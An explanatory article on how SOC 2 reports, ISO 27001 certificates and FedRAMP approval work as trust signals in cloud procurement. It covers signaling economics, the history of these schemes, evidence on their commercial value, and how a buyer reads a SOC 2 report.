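# SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP as Trust Signals in Cloud Procurement, and Whether AI Safety Can Be Certified the Same Way

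## Why cloud buyers turned to outside assessors

A company that moves its payroll or its customers' medical records to a cloud service is still responsible for that data, even though another company now holds it. Before signing, it wants to know whether the provider closes old accounts, patches its servers and notices intruders. It can rarely check for itself, so it relies on documents from outside assessors. Three of the best known are the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's safeguards; the ISO 27001 certificate, which an organization earns by managing information security as an international standard requires; and approval through FedRAMP, the US government's program for vetting cloud services. Each works as a trust signal, meaning visible evidence that buyers use as a proxy for a quality they cannot observe.

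Cloud providers have a fair reason for keeping customers out of their data centers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, doesn't give customers tours because each site hosts many customers, and a tour for one would give an outsider physical access to a site the others rely on. In 2012, even AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, needed a vice-president's permission to visit, according to The Register's *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres* (2012). He told a Sydney audience that tours "are not instructive". AWS instead refers customers to its SOC reports, and notes that ISO 27001 and FedRAMP also include independent reviews of physical security.

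The other obstacle is the number of customers. AWS has said it receives thousands of compliance questions a month, and hosting a visit takes far more staff time than answering a question. Accountants had faced this problem before the cloud existed. When many businesses hand work to the same provider, all their auditors may ask to test its safeguards on site, which disrupts the provider's business. *Replacing SAS 70* (Journal of Accountancy, 2010) describes the usual solution, in which the provider hires one certified public accountant (CPA) to examine the safeguards and write a report that every customer's auditor can use.

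ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines second-party assessment as assessment by someone with a user's interest in the thing assessed, and third-party assessment as assessment by someone independent of the provider and without that interest. A cloud buyer that replaces second-party assessment with third-party assessment gives up the ability to have its own auditor look at whatever it asks about.

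### Lemons and signals

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers know only the average. Its example is used cars, the bad ones of which Americans call "lemons". Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, both sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and buyers offer less.

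Akerlof gives an example in which hidden quality stops all trade. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If everyone could see quality, any sale could leave both sides better off. But suppose buyers can't see it. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average drops to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. However low the price goes, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of it to a buyer, so nobody buys.

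The cloud market has not disappeared, partly because customers also choose on features and convenience, which they can judge and the model leaves out. But a vendor that spends heavily on safeguards buyers cannot see will still struggle to charge more than a rival that skipped them. Akerlof observed that in such markets, one seller's good quality mainly benefits sellers as a group by raising the average, so each seller has a reason to cut corners.

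He also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, and licensing or certification. A large cloud provider can rely on its brand, but a startup selling to its first bank doesn't have one like that, and its guarantee is worth only what it could pay after a breach. The startup's obvious remaining option is a document from an outside assessor.

Whether such a document helps depends on who can get it, and at what cost. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that an employer can infer workers' ability from their education only if education costs able workers less, in money, time or effort. Otherwise, everyone facing the same wages gets the same amount of education, and the employer learns nothing from it. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches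 a set level of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level raises a worker's pay by 1. If doing so costs less productive workers more than 1 and more productive workers less than 1, only the more productive do it, which confirms the employer's belief that workers with that education are more productive.

For cloud vendors the same condition reads:

*cost to a careful vendor < value of the business won < cost to a careless vendor*

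In an illustrative case, a deal is worth $50,000 to a vendor after the expense of serving the customer, but the customer will sign only with a certified vendor. A careful vendor already has most of the safeguards and needs $30,000 to document them and pay the assessor. A careless vendor must first build the missing safeguards, which brings its total to $80,000. The careful vendor gains $20,000 by getting certified, while the careless one would lose $30,000 and so doesn't seek certification. A buyer who sees the certificate can therefore infer that the vendor is careful.

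Now suppose both vendors can buy the document for $6,000, because a lenient assessor accepts stock policies and checks little else. Each gains $44,000, so both buy it. If half of all vendors are careless, so are half of the document's holders, and the buyer learns nothing from it. The careful vendor still has to pay, because it would lose the sale without the document. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, describes something close to this in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*. He writes that software made SOC 2 affordable for small companies, and that merely having a report no longer distinguishes a seller.

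The calculation changes when a vendor can win more than one deal, because one document serves every customer who asks for it. This makes the document efficient, but it also means that a careless vendor that could win two such deals would collect $100,000 against a cost of $80,000, and so would buy the document too. The buyer may still benefit if the $80,000 paid for real repairs that made the vendor more careful. In Spence's example, by contrast, workers are equally productive however long they study. A security document can therefore be useful either by keeping careless vendors out or by making them more careful, though the $6,000 version probably does neither.

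Spence also cautioned that how hard a signal is to acquire may depend on one kind of ability and not another. If security certification is easiest for companies with orderly paperwork, buyers will learn from it which companies have orderly paperwork, but not necessarily which ones are secure.

### What the words mean and who does what

A *control* is a specific safeguard or procedure, such as removing a departing employee's access within a day. The *scope* of an assessment is the set of products, sites, teams and dates it covers. A buyer learns nothing from the assessment about a product outside the scope, even one the same company sells under the same brand.

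An *attestation* is an independent accountant's written opinion on a company's claims about its controls. A SOC 2 examination produces an attestation report, not a certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. A *certification* is a certification body's finding that an organization meets a published standard. *Accreditation* is an oversight body's formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial, and certifiers are not required to have it. ISO, the international standards organization, publishes standards but does not certify anyone, so a vendor that claims certification "by ISO" has either misdescribed its certificate or does not have one.

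An *authorization* is a government's decision to let its staff use a cloud service and to accept the risks. FedRAMP supports these decisions, but each agency must still complete its own authorization before it uses a service in a federal system. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the program changed its vocabulary partly because many people inside and outside government thought it made the decision for every agency. It now calls its own approval a "FedRAMP Certification", though the statutory term remains "FedRAMP authorization". In the same revision, FedRAMP (2026) replaced "third-party assessment organization", or 3PAO, with "assessor" as its term for an outside firm that examines services for the program.

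| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) | A joint committee of ISO and its sister body IEC | FedRAMP, drawing on federal security standards |
| Who assesses | A licensed CPA firm | A certification body, preferably an accredited one | An independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes, then FedRAMP itself |
| Who pays the outside assessor | The vendor | The organization seeking the certificate | The cloud provider |
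| Who relies on the result | Customers and prospects | Customers, trading partners and governments | Federal agencies making their own authorization decisions |

In all three schemes the assessed company hires the outside assessor, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. The buyer's role varies more. Under FedRAMP the government is the customer and also writes the rules, while a private company reading a SOC 2 report usually had no say in what the accountant examined.

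### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

SOC 2 grew out of a misused auditing standard. In 1992 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70, for companies whose outsourced work affects their financial statements. A health insurer, for instance, might pay another firm to process claims. The cost of those claims appeared in the insurer's financial statements, so the insurer's auditor needed evidence that the processor's figures were sound, which a SAS 70 report supplied. The standard did not list required controls, so the service provider chose which ones to describe, and its auditor examined those.

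Demand for SAS 70 audits jumped after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that tightened public companies' financial reporting duties. The magazine CFO reported in 2010 that most firms had put the audit on their checklist for vendors whose work affected their accounts. Software vendors began to advertise it as proof of much more than it covered. NetSuite, which sold online financial software, told website visitors that its SAS 70 "certification" meant customer data was "always backed up and safely stored". No such certification existed, and auditors' opinions contained no promises about the future. NetSuite changed the wording when the magazine asked about it. Dan Schroeder, an auditor who chaired an AICPA technology committee, said vendors were implying a level of assurance "that simply doesn't exist". Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thought the auditors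 were partly complicit.

The research firm Gartner was harsher in a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet as *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy* (2010). Its analyst Jay Heiser said that a vendor calling itself "SAS 70 certified" was showing either ignorance or deception. He argued that a customer could conclude from the fuller kind of report only that an audit firm had found that the provider performed the controls it had paid the firm to evaluate.

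Chris Schellman, who had led more than 500 SAS 70 audits, replied in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion*. He blamed people who misused the standard and wrote that the freedom to choose controls was its strength because it let an audit fit any business.

Gartner and Schellman disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Gartner accepted that the fuller report gave very high assurance about the controls the auditor had examined, and Schellman agreed that SAS 70 was not a security audit. Schellman's defense of flexibility holds for financial reporting, because the reader is another auditor who knows which controls the accounts depend on and can spot a gap. A security buyer may not know what is missing, so the defense fails in that case.

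Accountants had offered a more suitable attestation than SAS 70 since 2003. It was called Trust Services and covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Few US providers bought it, an AICPA vice-president told CFO magazine. Customers were asking for SAS 70 by name, so vendors had little to gain from paying for a better report.

Agcaoili and Barton (2013) recount in *CSA Drafts New SOC Position Paper* that the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three reports in June 2011. SOC 1 kept the original financial purpose. SOC 2 covered the security assessments that the market had been using SAS 70 for, and prescribed criteria for the auditor to apply. SOC 3 was a shorter version for the public. The vendor still chose its auditor and decided which systems the report covered. Before the change, CFO magazine had warned that nothing would stop vendors from exaggerating the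 new reports as they had the old one. Schroeder told the magazine that this would improve substantially only if businesspeople understood the new terms.

### British and federal routes

ISO 27001 began as an advisory code of practice. A working party of the UK trade ministry and leading British companies started work on it in 1992, according to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*, and it was published in February 1995 as British Standard BS 7799. Organizations could invite an independent inspection against it, but at first they could not be formally certified. According to GIAC, the ministry commissioned a certification scheme in 1998, and the national accreditation body approved six certifiers for it. *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (Humphries, 2024) reports that the standard's second part, BS 7799-2, became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. The scheme therefore included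 accredited certifiers before the standard became international. SAS 70, by contrast, came from the accounting profession and relied on that profession's licensing and discipline.

FedRAMP was created because US agencies were running overlapping and inconsistent security reviews of cloud services. *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*, a memo issued on December 8, 2011 by the federal chief information officer, Steven VanRoekel, set up a common process with standard requirements, accredited outside assessors and a shared store of security documents, so that a second agency could reuse the work done for the first. A board drawn from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration could grant a provisional authorization, which each agency would then use in deciding whether to grant its own. The White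 House budget office rescinded the memo in July 2024 and issued new instructions for modernizing the program.

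## How assurance documents enter a cloud purchase and what they are worth to the seller

A buyer usually asks for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate after someone in the business has picked a product and before anyone has signed a contract. Suppose an insurer wants a cloud tool for handling claims that will store customers' medical details. The insurer's security team may have a few weeks to decide whether the vendor is safe enough, while also reviewing other vendors.

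### From the first request to the yearly renewal

The team first ranks the vendor by the harm it could cause. It asks what data the vendor will hold, whether the product will connect to the insurer's systems, and how long the insurer could manage without it. A service for ordering office lunches holds little more than names and work email addresses, so it may get no review at all. The claims tool goes into the highest tier. Because buyers rank vendors this way, a vendor can sell to small customers for years before its first bank or hospital asks for a document it doesn't have.

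The team then asks for the document itself, which in the US is typically a SOC 2 Type 2 report. For this report, an accountant tests whether the vendor's controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date. Because a Type 2 report can't be finished until its period has passed, a vendor that starts when the customer asks will probably be too late for that sale. It may offer a Type 1 report and promise a Type 2 by a set date, and some buyers sign on those terms.

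A security questionnaire often comes with the request, because the shared report may leave out things this insurer cares about, such as which country the data is stored in or which subcontractors can see it. Some buyers send several hundred questions of their own. Others use a standard set, which lets the vendor reuse its answers. One such set is the Cloud Security Alliance's Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire, whose fourth version has 261 questions.

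The Alliance also runs a free public registry, STAR, where a buyer can look up a cloud service before contacting the vendor. At the first level, vendors post their own answers to the questionnaire, which saves the buyer an exchange of emails, but no outsider checks the answers. The second level requires an outside assessment against the Alliance's list of cloud controls. Vendors usually combine this assessment with a SOC 2 examination or an ISO 27001 audit, so it adds cloud-specific checks to a document the buyer may already have requested.

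Vendors normally release a full SOC 2 report only under a confidentiality agreement, because it describes their systems and lists the tests they failed. Many let prospective customers accept the terms and download the report online. An ISO 27001 certificate is short and contains no test results, so a vendor can publish it, though many don't. For *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen checked the websites of 97 large technology and communications companies in Finland in spring 2025. They found that 35 held the certificate and 18 of those had put it online.

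If the review goes well, the insurer's lawyers write some of the findings into the contract. The vendor may have to keep its certificate valid, send each new report, fix serious failures and tell the insurer about a breach within a set number of hours. Vendors often ask customers to accept the report in place of an inspection, but some customers cannot give up the right to inspect. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets security rules for financial firms and, as Özmen and colleagues note, also covers technology companies that supply them. It requires contracts for services that support critical functions to include rights of inspection and audit.

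Every year, the insurer asks for the latest SOC 2 report, checks whether the scope has changed, and may rank the vendor again if the product now holds more data. The insurer seldom leaves after a yearly review, because moving thousands of claims to another system is expensive. The buyer has the most bargaining power before first signing the contract, which is one reason vendors think of these documents as sales material.

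### Which document a buyer asks for

Private companies in the US mostly ask for SOC 2, and buyers in Europe and Asia more often ask for ISO 27001. A vendor selling in several regions often has both. US federal agencies use FedRAMP. A buyer may still accept whichever document the vendor has if it covers the product being bought.

Sometimes the law or the tender requires a certificate. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that a company meets a basic standard in five areas, including firewalls and software updates. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) explains that companies need this certificate to bid for government contracts that involve sensitive or personal information. In China, tenders in government, finance and telecommunications often either require ISO 27001 or weight it heavily in scoring, according to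 *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade*, a study by Wu, Liu and Niu that ISO funded.

When a tender requires the certificate, a company must have it to win, but gains no advantage over other certified bidders. If the tender awards points for the certificate instead, having it can decide a close contest.

The seller's industry matters more clearly than the buyer's. *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 125 certified companies in Germany. Technology and communications companies rated customer demand highest of twelve reasons for getting certified, with an average score of 4.37. Other companies gave it an average of 3.29 and rated preventing incidents highest. Only 17 of the 125 said that Germany's IT security law required them to be certified.

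Weak regulation may also increase demand for a private certificate. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind compared 128 countries from 2006 to 2017, and their results suggest that organizations use ISO 27001 as a signal especially where the rules are less strict. This may be because buyers in stricter countries can rely partly on the law. But DORA and similar rules can also increase demand by giving regulated buyers a reason to require more evidence from suppliers.

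### One report for 200 customers

A shared assessment can save more hours than people expect. For example, if a vendor has 200 customers, and a full review by each takes 40 hours of the customer's time and 20 of the vendor's, the reviews take 12,000 hours in total. If the vendor instead commissions a SOC 2 report, it might spend 400 hours gathering evidence, and the accountant might spend 300. If each customer then needs five hours to read the report, and the vendor needs one hour to handle each customer's request, the total is 1,900 hours. These figures are illustrative.

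| | 200 separate reviews | One report, 200 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' hours | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Vendor's hours | 4,000 | 600 |
| Accountant's hours | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 12,000 | 1,900 |

Counting everyone's hours, the break-even point is 13 customers. The vendor does worse than the group as a whole because it pays the accountant while its customers get most of the saving. On these numbers, it needs 22 customers before it saves any of its own time. If the accountant charges $30,000 and an hour of the vendor's staff time costs $75, the fee equals another 400 hours, and the vendor needs 43 customers to come out ahead.

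Questionnaires also reduce the saving. If each of the 200 customers reads the report and still sends questions that take the vendor ten hours to answer, the vendor's total rises from 600 hours to 2,600. That is still fewer than 4,000, but the vendor loses more than half of its saving.

A startup with ten customers therefore cannot justify the report by the reviews it avoids, and has to expect the report to bring in new business. How much new business it needs depends on the report's price, for which good independent figures are scarce.

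In *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, Deane, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) put the average cost of ISO 27001 certification at about $100,000 and say that large listed companies should expect to pay more. Özmen and colleagues cite a cost above €50,000, taken from a 2018 study of certified companies in Portugal, and a duration of 6 to 18 months. Both cost estimates predate much of the software that now automates evidence collection, so they are a better guide to the scale of the cost than to current prices. Costs rise with the size of the organization and the number of missing safeguards.

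Time may be a bigger obstacle to certification than money. The German companies in the survey by Mirtsch and colleagues rated the time investment highest, at 4.16, followed by the need for outside consultants at 3.80 and high costs at 3.55. The work also continues after certification, since the certifier returns for yearly checks and repeats the full audit after three years.

Most published price ranges for SOC 2 come from audit firms and software companies that sell the service, and they often omit the vendor's staff time. The time to get a report is easier to estimate. A vendor that needs two months to fix gaps, chooses a three-month test period and waits six weeks for the report will have a Type 2 report after about six and a half months. With a twelve-month test period, it would take more than fifteen months. Buyers expect a new report each year, so the vendor must pay the accountant's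 fee annually.

### How investors reacted

Most research on the commercial value of these certificates looks at share prices, which are public, while sales records are not. Researchers use a method called an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, predict the return for the days around an event, and subtract the prediction from what happened:

*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

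Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. In an example from Malliouris and Simpson, a subsidiary of the British outsourcing company Capita renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate on December 6, 2017. The market index rose 0.195% that day, which implied a gain of 0.039% for Capita. Its shares rose 0.787%, so the abnormal return was 0.748%. A single abnormal return means very little, because any other news could have moved the price, so researchers average many events in the hope that unrelated news cancels out.

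Deane and colleagues studied share price changes around 111 announcements of new ISO 27001 certificates by US-listed companies between 2005 and 2015, after excluding 13 that coincided with other major news, such as a court case. Over the day of the announcement and the day before, the shares gained an average of 0.72% more than expected, and about 62% of the companies did better than expected. The shares showed no significant further movement in the next 20 trading days.

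Gains varied considerably around the average. Manufacturers gained 1.12% and financial companies 1.07%, while the other 73 companies, most of them in software or communications, averaged roughly 0.5%. The smallest third of the companies gained 1.25% and the largest third 0.40%, though size was not significant after controlling for industry and date. Several very large data breaches occurred in 2013. Announcements from that year onward brought an average gain of 1.02%, while earlier ones brought 0.45%, which was not statistically significant.

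Deane and colleagues multiply the average gain by the average company's market value and get $263 million per certificate. That figure is much too high to guide managers, because a few very large companies pull up the average market value, and their shares reacted least. For the median company, worth about $6.9 billion, the same 0.72% gain is about $49 million. Even this is hundreds of times the cost of certification, which suggests that investors were responding to more than the certificate or that the estimate is imprecise.

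Earlier work had found no benefit from certification. Shoraka's *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (2011) concluded that markets did not react to certification and that it created no economic value for the certified companies. Özmen and colleagues also describe a related paper by Tejay and Shoraka, which used 32 US companies, and a 2016 study by Hsu and colleagues, which found no positive effect among 25 companies in Europe and the US.

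These results conflict with the later one less than they seem to. Deane and colleagues' test statistic was about 2.5, and values above roughly 2 count as significant. The same average gain across 32 equally volatile companies, instead of 111, would produce a value of only about 1.35. A study that small would usually miss an effect of 0.72%, so not finding one is weak evidence that there is no effect.

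Malliouris and Simpson's results are harder to reconcile. They studied 76 ISO 27001 certifications of listed companies or their subsidiaries worldwide. For the 74 with enough data, the shares fell an average of 1.17% more than expected over six trading days, and about 70% of the reactions were negative. For 145 Cyber Essentials certifications, the average reaction was a 1.06% gain.

The positive Cyber Essentials result is less reliable than the negative ISO 27001 result, which was more consistent across the statistical tests. The median gain for Cyber Essentials was only 0.20%, and limiting the influence of extreme cases reduced the average to 0.30%. The 145 events came from 62 companies, so many were repeat certifications or involved different parts of the same group.

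Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors liked Cyber Essentials because it gives companies access to British government contracts, and disliked ISO 27001 because it has many more controls and leads to further spending. Earlier research they review gives the first explanation some support. In one study, share prices rose after security investments that a company could exploit commercially and fell after those meant only to improve security.

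However, cost alone does not explain the ISO 27001 losses well. A $100,000 expense would equal 1.17% of a company's value only if the company were worth about $8.5 million. For a much larger company to lose the same percentage, investors would have to expect follow-up spending many times larger than the cost of certification, or see the certificate as a sign of a hidden problem.

Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement between this study and Deane and colleagues' study. Deane's team used press releases, which investors could read and which companies issued only if they thought their certificates were worth announcing. Malliouris and Simpson used the dates in a certification directory, which few investors are likely to watch. In their sample, 58 of the 76 certificates belonged to subsidiaries, which may be a small part of the company whose shares they measured. Only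 nine of the companies were American. Malliouris and Simpson also measured shares over up to six days instead of two, which leaves more room for unrelated news to affect the results.

A certificate could also help a seller by limiting the damage after a breach. *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* reports an online experiment in which 202 participants judged a company that had suffered a breach. A certificate from an independent body softened their reaction, but a connection between the certifier and the company's financial auditor could weaken that effect. A good record on social responsibility also helped, though having both did not necessarily help more than having one. Shoraka, however, found no difference in how real markets reacted to breaches at certified and uncertified companies. Participants in the experiment knew about the certificate,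 whereas real investors may not.

None of this shows whether a certificate wins customers. Share prices reflect everything investors expect to affect future profits, including the cost of possible breaches and the competence of management. The gain that Deane and colleagues measured could come entirely from lower expected losses, without one extra sale. Conversely, if a company would lose half its customers without a certificate, but investors had always assumed it would get one, the announcement would not move the price. Most startups deciding whether to pay for a first SOC 2 report also have no listed shares.

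### Profits and sales after certification

Company accounts give more direct evidence of what certification is worth to the seller. *Information security and value creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022) compared 143 US-listed companies that obtained ISO 27001 with similar companies that had not. According to Podrecca's doctoral thesis, which contains the same analysis, each certified company had about seven comparison companies on average, chosen for similar size and performance two years before certification and, where possible, from the same industry.

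From two years before certification to two years after, the certified companies' return on assets (profit relative to everything the company owns) rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points more than the comparison would predict. The median was 1.6 points. Most of the improvement came in the second year after certification, a delay Podrecca attributes to the time employees need to absorb new procedures. Good management could also explain both the decision to seek certification and the higher profitability, and matching on past results cannot fully rule that out.

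Sales growth, by contrast, improved by an average of 8.9 percentage points more than expected in the year before the certificate arrived, with no significant gain afterward. If customers were responding to the finished certificate, one would expect the gain to come after it arrived.

Podrecca offers two explanations. Customers may require certification before they start doing business, and preparing for it may already improve relations with buyers. The way buyers write contracts suggests a third. A vendor may win a large customer by promising to get certified within a year, in which case the sale causes the certification. Podrecca found that the certified companies were not already pulling ahead three years before certification, which makes a long-running advantage less likely but does not rule out a big contract signed just before the audit work began.

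The sales result is also the least consistent finding in this research. An earlier paper, *Performance implications of ISO/IEC 27001 certification* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2021), reported better profitability and labor productivity but no effect on sales.

In the thesis, companies with a larger share of foreign sales gained more from certification, which fits the idea that an international certificate helps most with customers who don't know the company. The gain in return on assets was about 0.8 points smaller for each year a company delayed certification. Podrecca suggests that as certificates have spread, they may have changed from a way to stand out into a condition of doing business.

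A certificate's value may also depend on whether customers hear about it. *Research on the impact of information security certification and concealment* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) examined both certification and publicity about it in relation to financial performance among Chinese listed companies. Publicity varied widely in the Finnish study, where Özmen and colleagues classed 16 of the 35 certified companies as highly active in communicating about security and 15 as largely or entirely inactive. The inactive companies may still use their certificates by sending them to customers who ask.

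### Evidence of deals won

The closest thing to direct evidence about sales comes from certified companies' own reports. In the German survey by Mirtsch and colleagues, technology and communications companies gave "certificate-related sales increase" an average rating of 3.51, and other companies gave it 2.53. Both groups rated improvements in employee awareness and security above 4. Commercial benefits had no significant effect on whether companies considered certification worthwhile overall.

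These ratings deserve some caution. The researchers warn that respondents may remember their original motives in a way that fits later results, and that people responsible for a management system tend to rate it favorably. The survey also included only certified companies, so it cannot show how similar companies fared without a certificate. The gap between the two groups is still informative, because the same optimism would presumably affect both. The gap also fits the finding that technology companies face more demand from customers.

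Case studies are more specific, but it is easier to choose only successful ones. In an ISO-funded study, Wu and colleagues describe two Chinese technology companies, H3C and DPtech, whose certification directly influenced which projects they won. The study also finds that countries with more certificates have more digital trade, but a country with a large software industry would probably have more of both anyway. *Business Impacts of International Standards for Information Security Management* reports positive effects at companies that used the standards. It came out of a project that Rotterdam School of Management began with BSI British Standards, whose parent organization sells standards and certification.

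Podrecca also writes, citing earlier work, that certification shortens contracting by making individual customers' on-site audits unnecessary. The hours counted above make this plausible, but his own data are yearly accounts, which don't show how long any contract took to negotiate.

None of these studies measures win rates, prices or the time from first contact to signature. Most software companies record their sales opportunities and why they lost them, so the data exist. A researcher could compare similar deals at the same vendor before and after its first SOC 2 report, or compare bidders with and without a certificate in the same tenders. The first comparison would need care, because vendors often seek a report just as they begin pursuing larger customers, who take longer to sign with or without one.

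Until someone does this, a seller has to work from its own records. If certification costs $100,000 and a new contract brings in $20,000 of profit, then to break even the seller needs five contracts that it would otherwise have lost. A vendor that keeps losing prospects because it has no report can count those cases, but one that has never been asked for a report has little basis for expecting the same return.

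## Reading a SOC 2 report

Suppose the claims vendor from the earlier example sends the insurer a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Most of it is a long table of controls and tests, and the insurer's reviewer may have only an afternoon to read it. It makes sense to start with the auditor's opinion and then check which system, dates and promises it covers, because the tests can be irrelevant if these don't match what the insurer needs. The reviewer can then read the tests and the vendor's replies to any failures.

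An AICPA chart published by the Department of Labor (2022) lists the components of a Type 2 report, beginning with the vendor's description of its system and a written assertion by its managers. The auditor supplies the opinion, the tests and their results.

### The auditor's opinion

The opinion is a letter in which the CPA firm names the vendor, the system, the categories and the dates. If the insurer is buying a mobile app and the letter lists only the web service, the report is on a different product.

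In a Type 2 letter, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the vendor's description is fair, whether the design of its controls was suitable, and whether those controls worked throughout the period. A Type 1 letter leaves out how the controls worked over time. For example, a vendor may require its IT team to close a departing employee's accounts within a day. A Type 1 auditor working as of June 30 can confirm that the rule exists and that the team has a process for following it. A Type 2 auditor covering January to June also picks people who left in those months and compares each person's last day with the date their accounts closed.

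Auditors use four kinds of opinion. The best is called "unqualified", which here means "without reservations".

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The vendor's claims hold in all important respects | Read on, because single failures may still matter |
| Qualified | The claims hold except for a stated problem | Find the problem and decide whether it affects this purchase |
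| Adverse | The problems are so serious and widespread that the claims do not hold | Treat the vendor as having failed |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion | Ask why, and treat the controls as unexamined |

Most vendors get an unqualified opinion, the best result. CBIZ's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, a 2024 benchmark study of SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports combined, found qualified opinions in 10.9% of reports, up from 8% a year earlier. The 2023 benchmark used a little over 150 reports, according to Pivot Point Security. If the 2024 sample was about the same size, the increase amounts to four or five reports, too few to show a trend.

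A vendor can also receive an unqualified opinion when some of its controls failed. CBIZ found that many reports with eight to ten failures had unqualified opinions. The auditor may have judged those failures minor, or decided that other controls made up for them, but a buyer who reads only the opinion won't learn about them. Nearly nine in ten opinions are unqualified, so the opinion alone does little to distinguish careful vendors from careless ones.

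### What the vendor asserts and describes

The managers' assertion is a short statement that the description is fair and that the controls worked. It makes the managers responsible for these claims, which the auditor then examines. The reviewer can check in a minute that the assertion and the opinion cover the same system, categories and dates. If the auditor has qualified the opinion but the managers still assert that everything worked, the managers may not accept the finding, and the insurer should ask them about it.

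The system description deserves more time. The vendor writes it under the AICPA's 2018 description criteria, with guidance revised in 2022. The criteria require the vendor to describe its services, its main promises to customers, and the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind them. The vendor must also disclose significant security incidents and important changes during the period. *SOC 2 report contents explained*, an online guide, says that bad descriptions read like marketing copy.

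A practical way to read the description is to follow one medical record through it. An insurer's employee uploads the record to the application, which stores it in a database. The vendor copies the database to a backup, a support worker may open the record to answer a question, and someone eventually deletes the record. If engineers also keep a copy for testing and the description omits it, the auditor probably did not examine who can read that copy.

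The auditor judges a vendor's controls by whether they were good enough to keep the vendor's promises. A vendor that promises 99% availability can be down for almost 88 hours a year and still keep its promise, while one that promises 99.9% is allowed less than nine hours. Two vendors could therefore get the same opinion on availability while offering very different services.

### Five categories, and controls of the vendor's choosing

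Every SOC 2 report must include security, which covers protection against unauthorized access and damage. The vendor can add up to four other categories. Availability covers whether customers can use the service when they need it, and processing integrity covers whether the system handles data completely and accurately. Confidentiality covers any information the vendor has agreed to protect, while privacy covers how the vendor collects, uses and deletes personal information. Only about 15% of the SOC 2 reports in the 2023 benchmark covered security alone, according to Pivot Point Security.

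The insurer has reason to want all five categories covered. It would lose money if the tool miscalculated payments, and its customers would suffer if the tool leaked their medical details or went down for a week. If the vendor left out processing integrity, the auditor has given no opinion on whether the tool calculates payments correctly, even if the vendor's description discusses accuracy at length.

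The five categories currently contain 61 criteria, 33 of them for security, according to *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an article for the compliance software company Secureframe. Each vendor designs its own controls to meet the criteria. For instance, one security criterion requires a company to remove users' credentials when it no longer authorizes their access. One vendor might meet it with software that closes accounts within an hour of a departure, and another with a rule that gives the IT team five business days. Both vendors can pass if each follows its own rule.

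Each criterion comes with "points of focus" from the AICPA that describe features an auditor may look for. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that these are guidance and that a vendor's controls do not have to address all of them. The vendor and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole.

SOC 2 therefore fixes only part of what was wrong with using SAS 70 as a security audit. A vendor can no longer leave out access control, but it still decides how strict that control will be. The reviewer has to read the controls themselves, because "no exceptions noted" means only that the vendor followed its own rules.

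It is especially hard to show that a vendor has broken a vague rule. A vendor whose control is to fix software flaws "based on risk" can defend almost any delay, whereas if the control is to fix critical flaws within seven days, an auditor can compare dates and find a failure. The accounting firm EY argues in *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* that, because AI has sped up the threats vendors face, such general wording may no longer be enough, nor may a yearly penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in.

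### Work that falls to customers and subcontractors

In the report, the vendor lists "complementary user entity controls", which are tasks it expects customers to do, such as removing their former employees from the product, turning on two-step login and limiting who has administrator rights. The auditor's opinion assumes that customers do these tasks, but the auditor doesn't check. If a claims handler leaves the insurer and nobody there closes the account, that person can keep reading medical records even if all the vendor's controls work. The reviewer should assign each task to a named person at the insurer before the tool goes live.

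Subcontractors can leave a bigger gap. The claims vendor probably rents its servers from a large cloud provider, which the AICPA calls a "subservice organization". The auditor can include the provider's controls in the examination or "carve out" the provider, leaving its controls untested. Carving out is common because large providers have their own SOC 2 reports. The insurer then needs the provider's report as well, and should check that it covers the services and regions the vendor uses and roughly the same months as the vendor's report.

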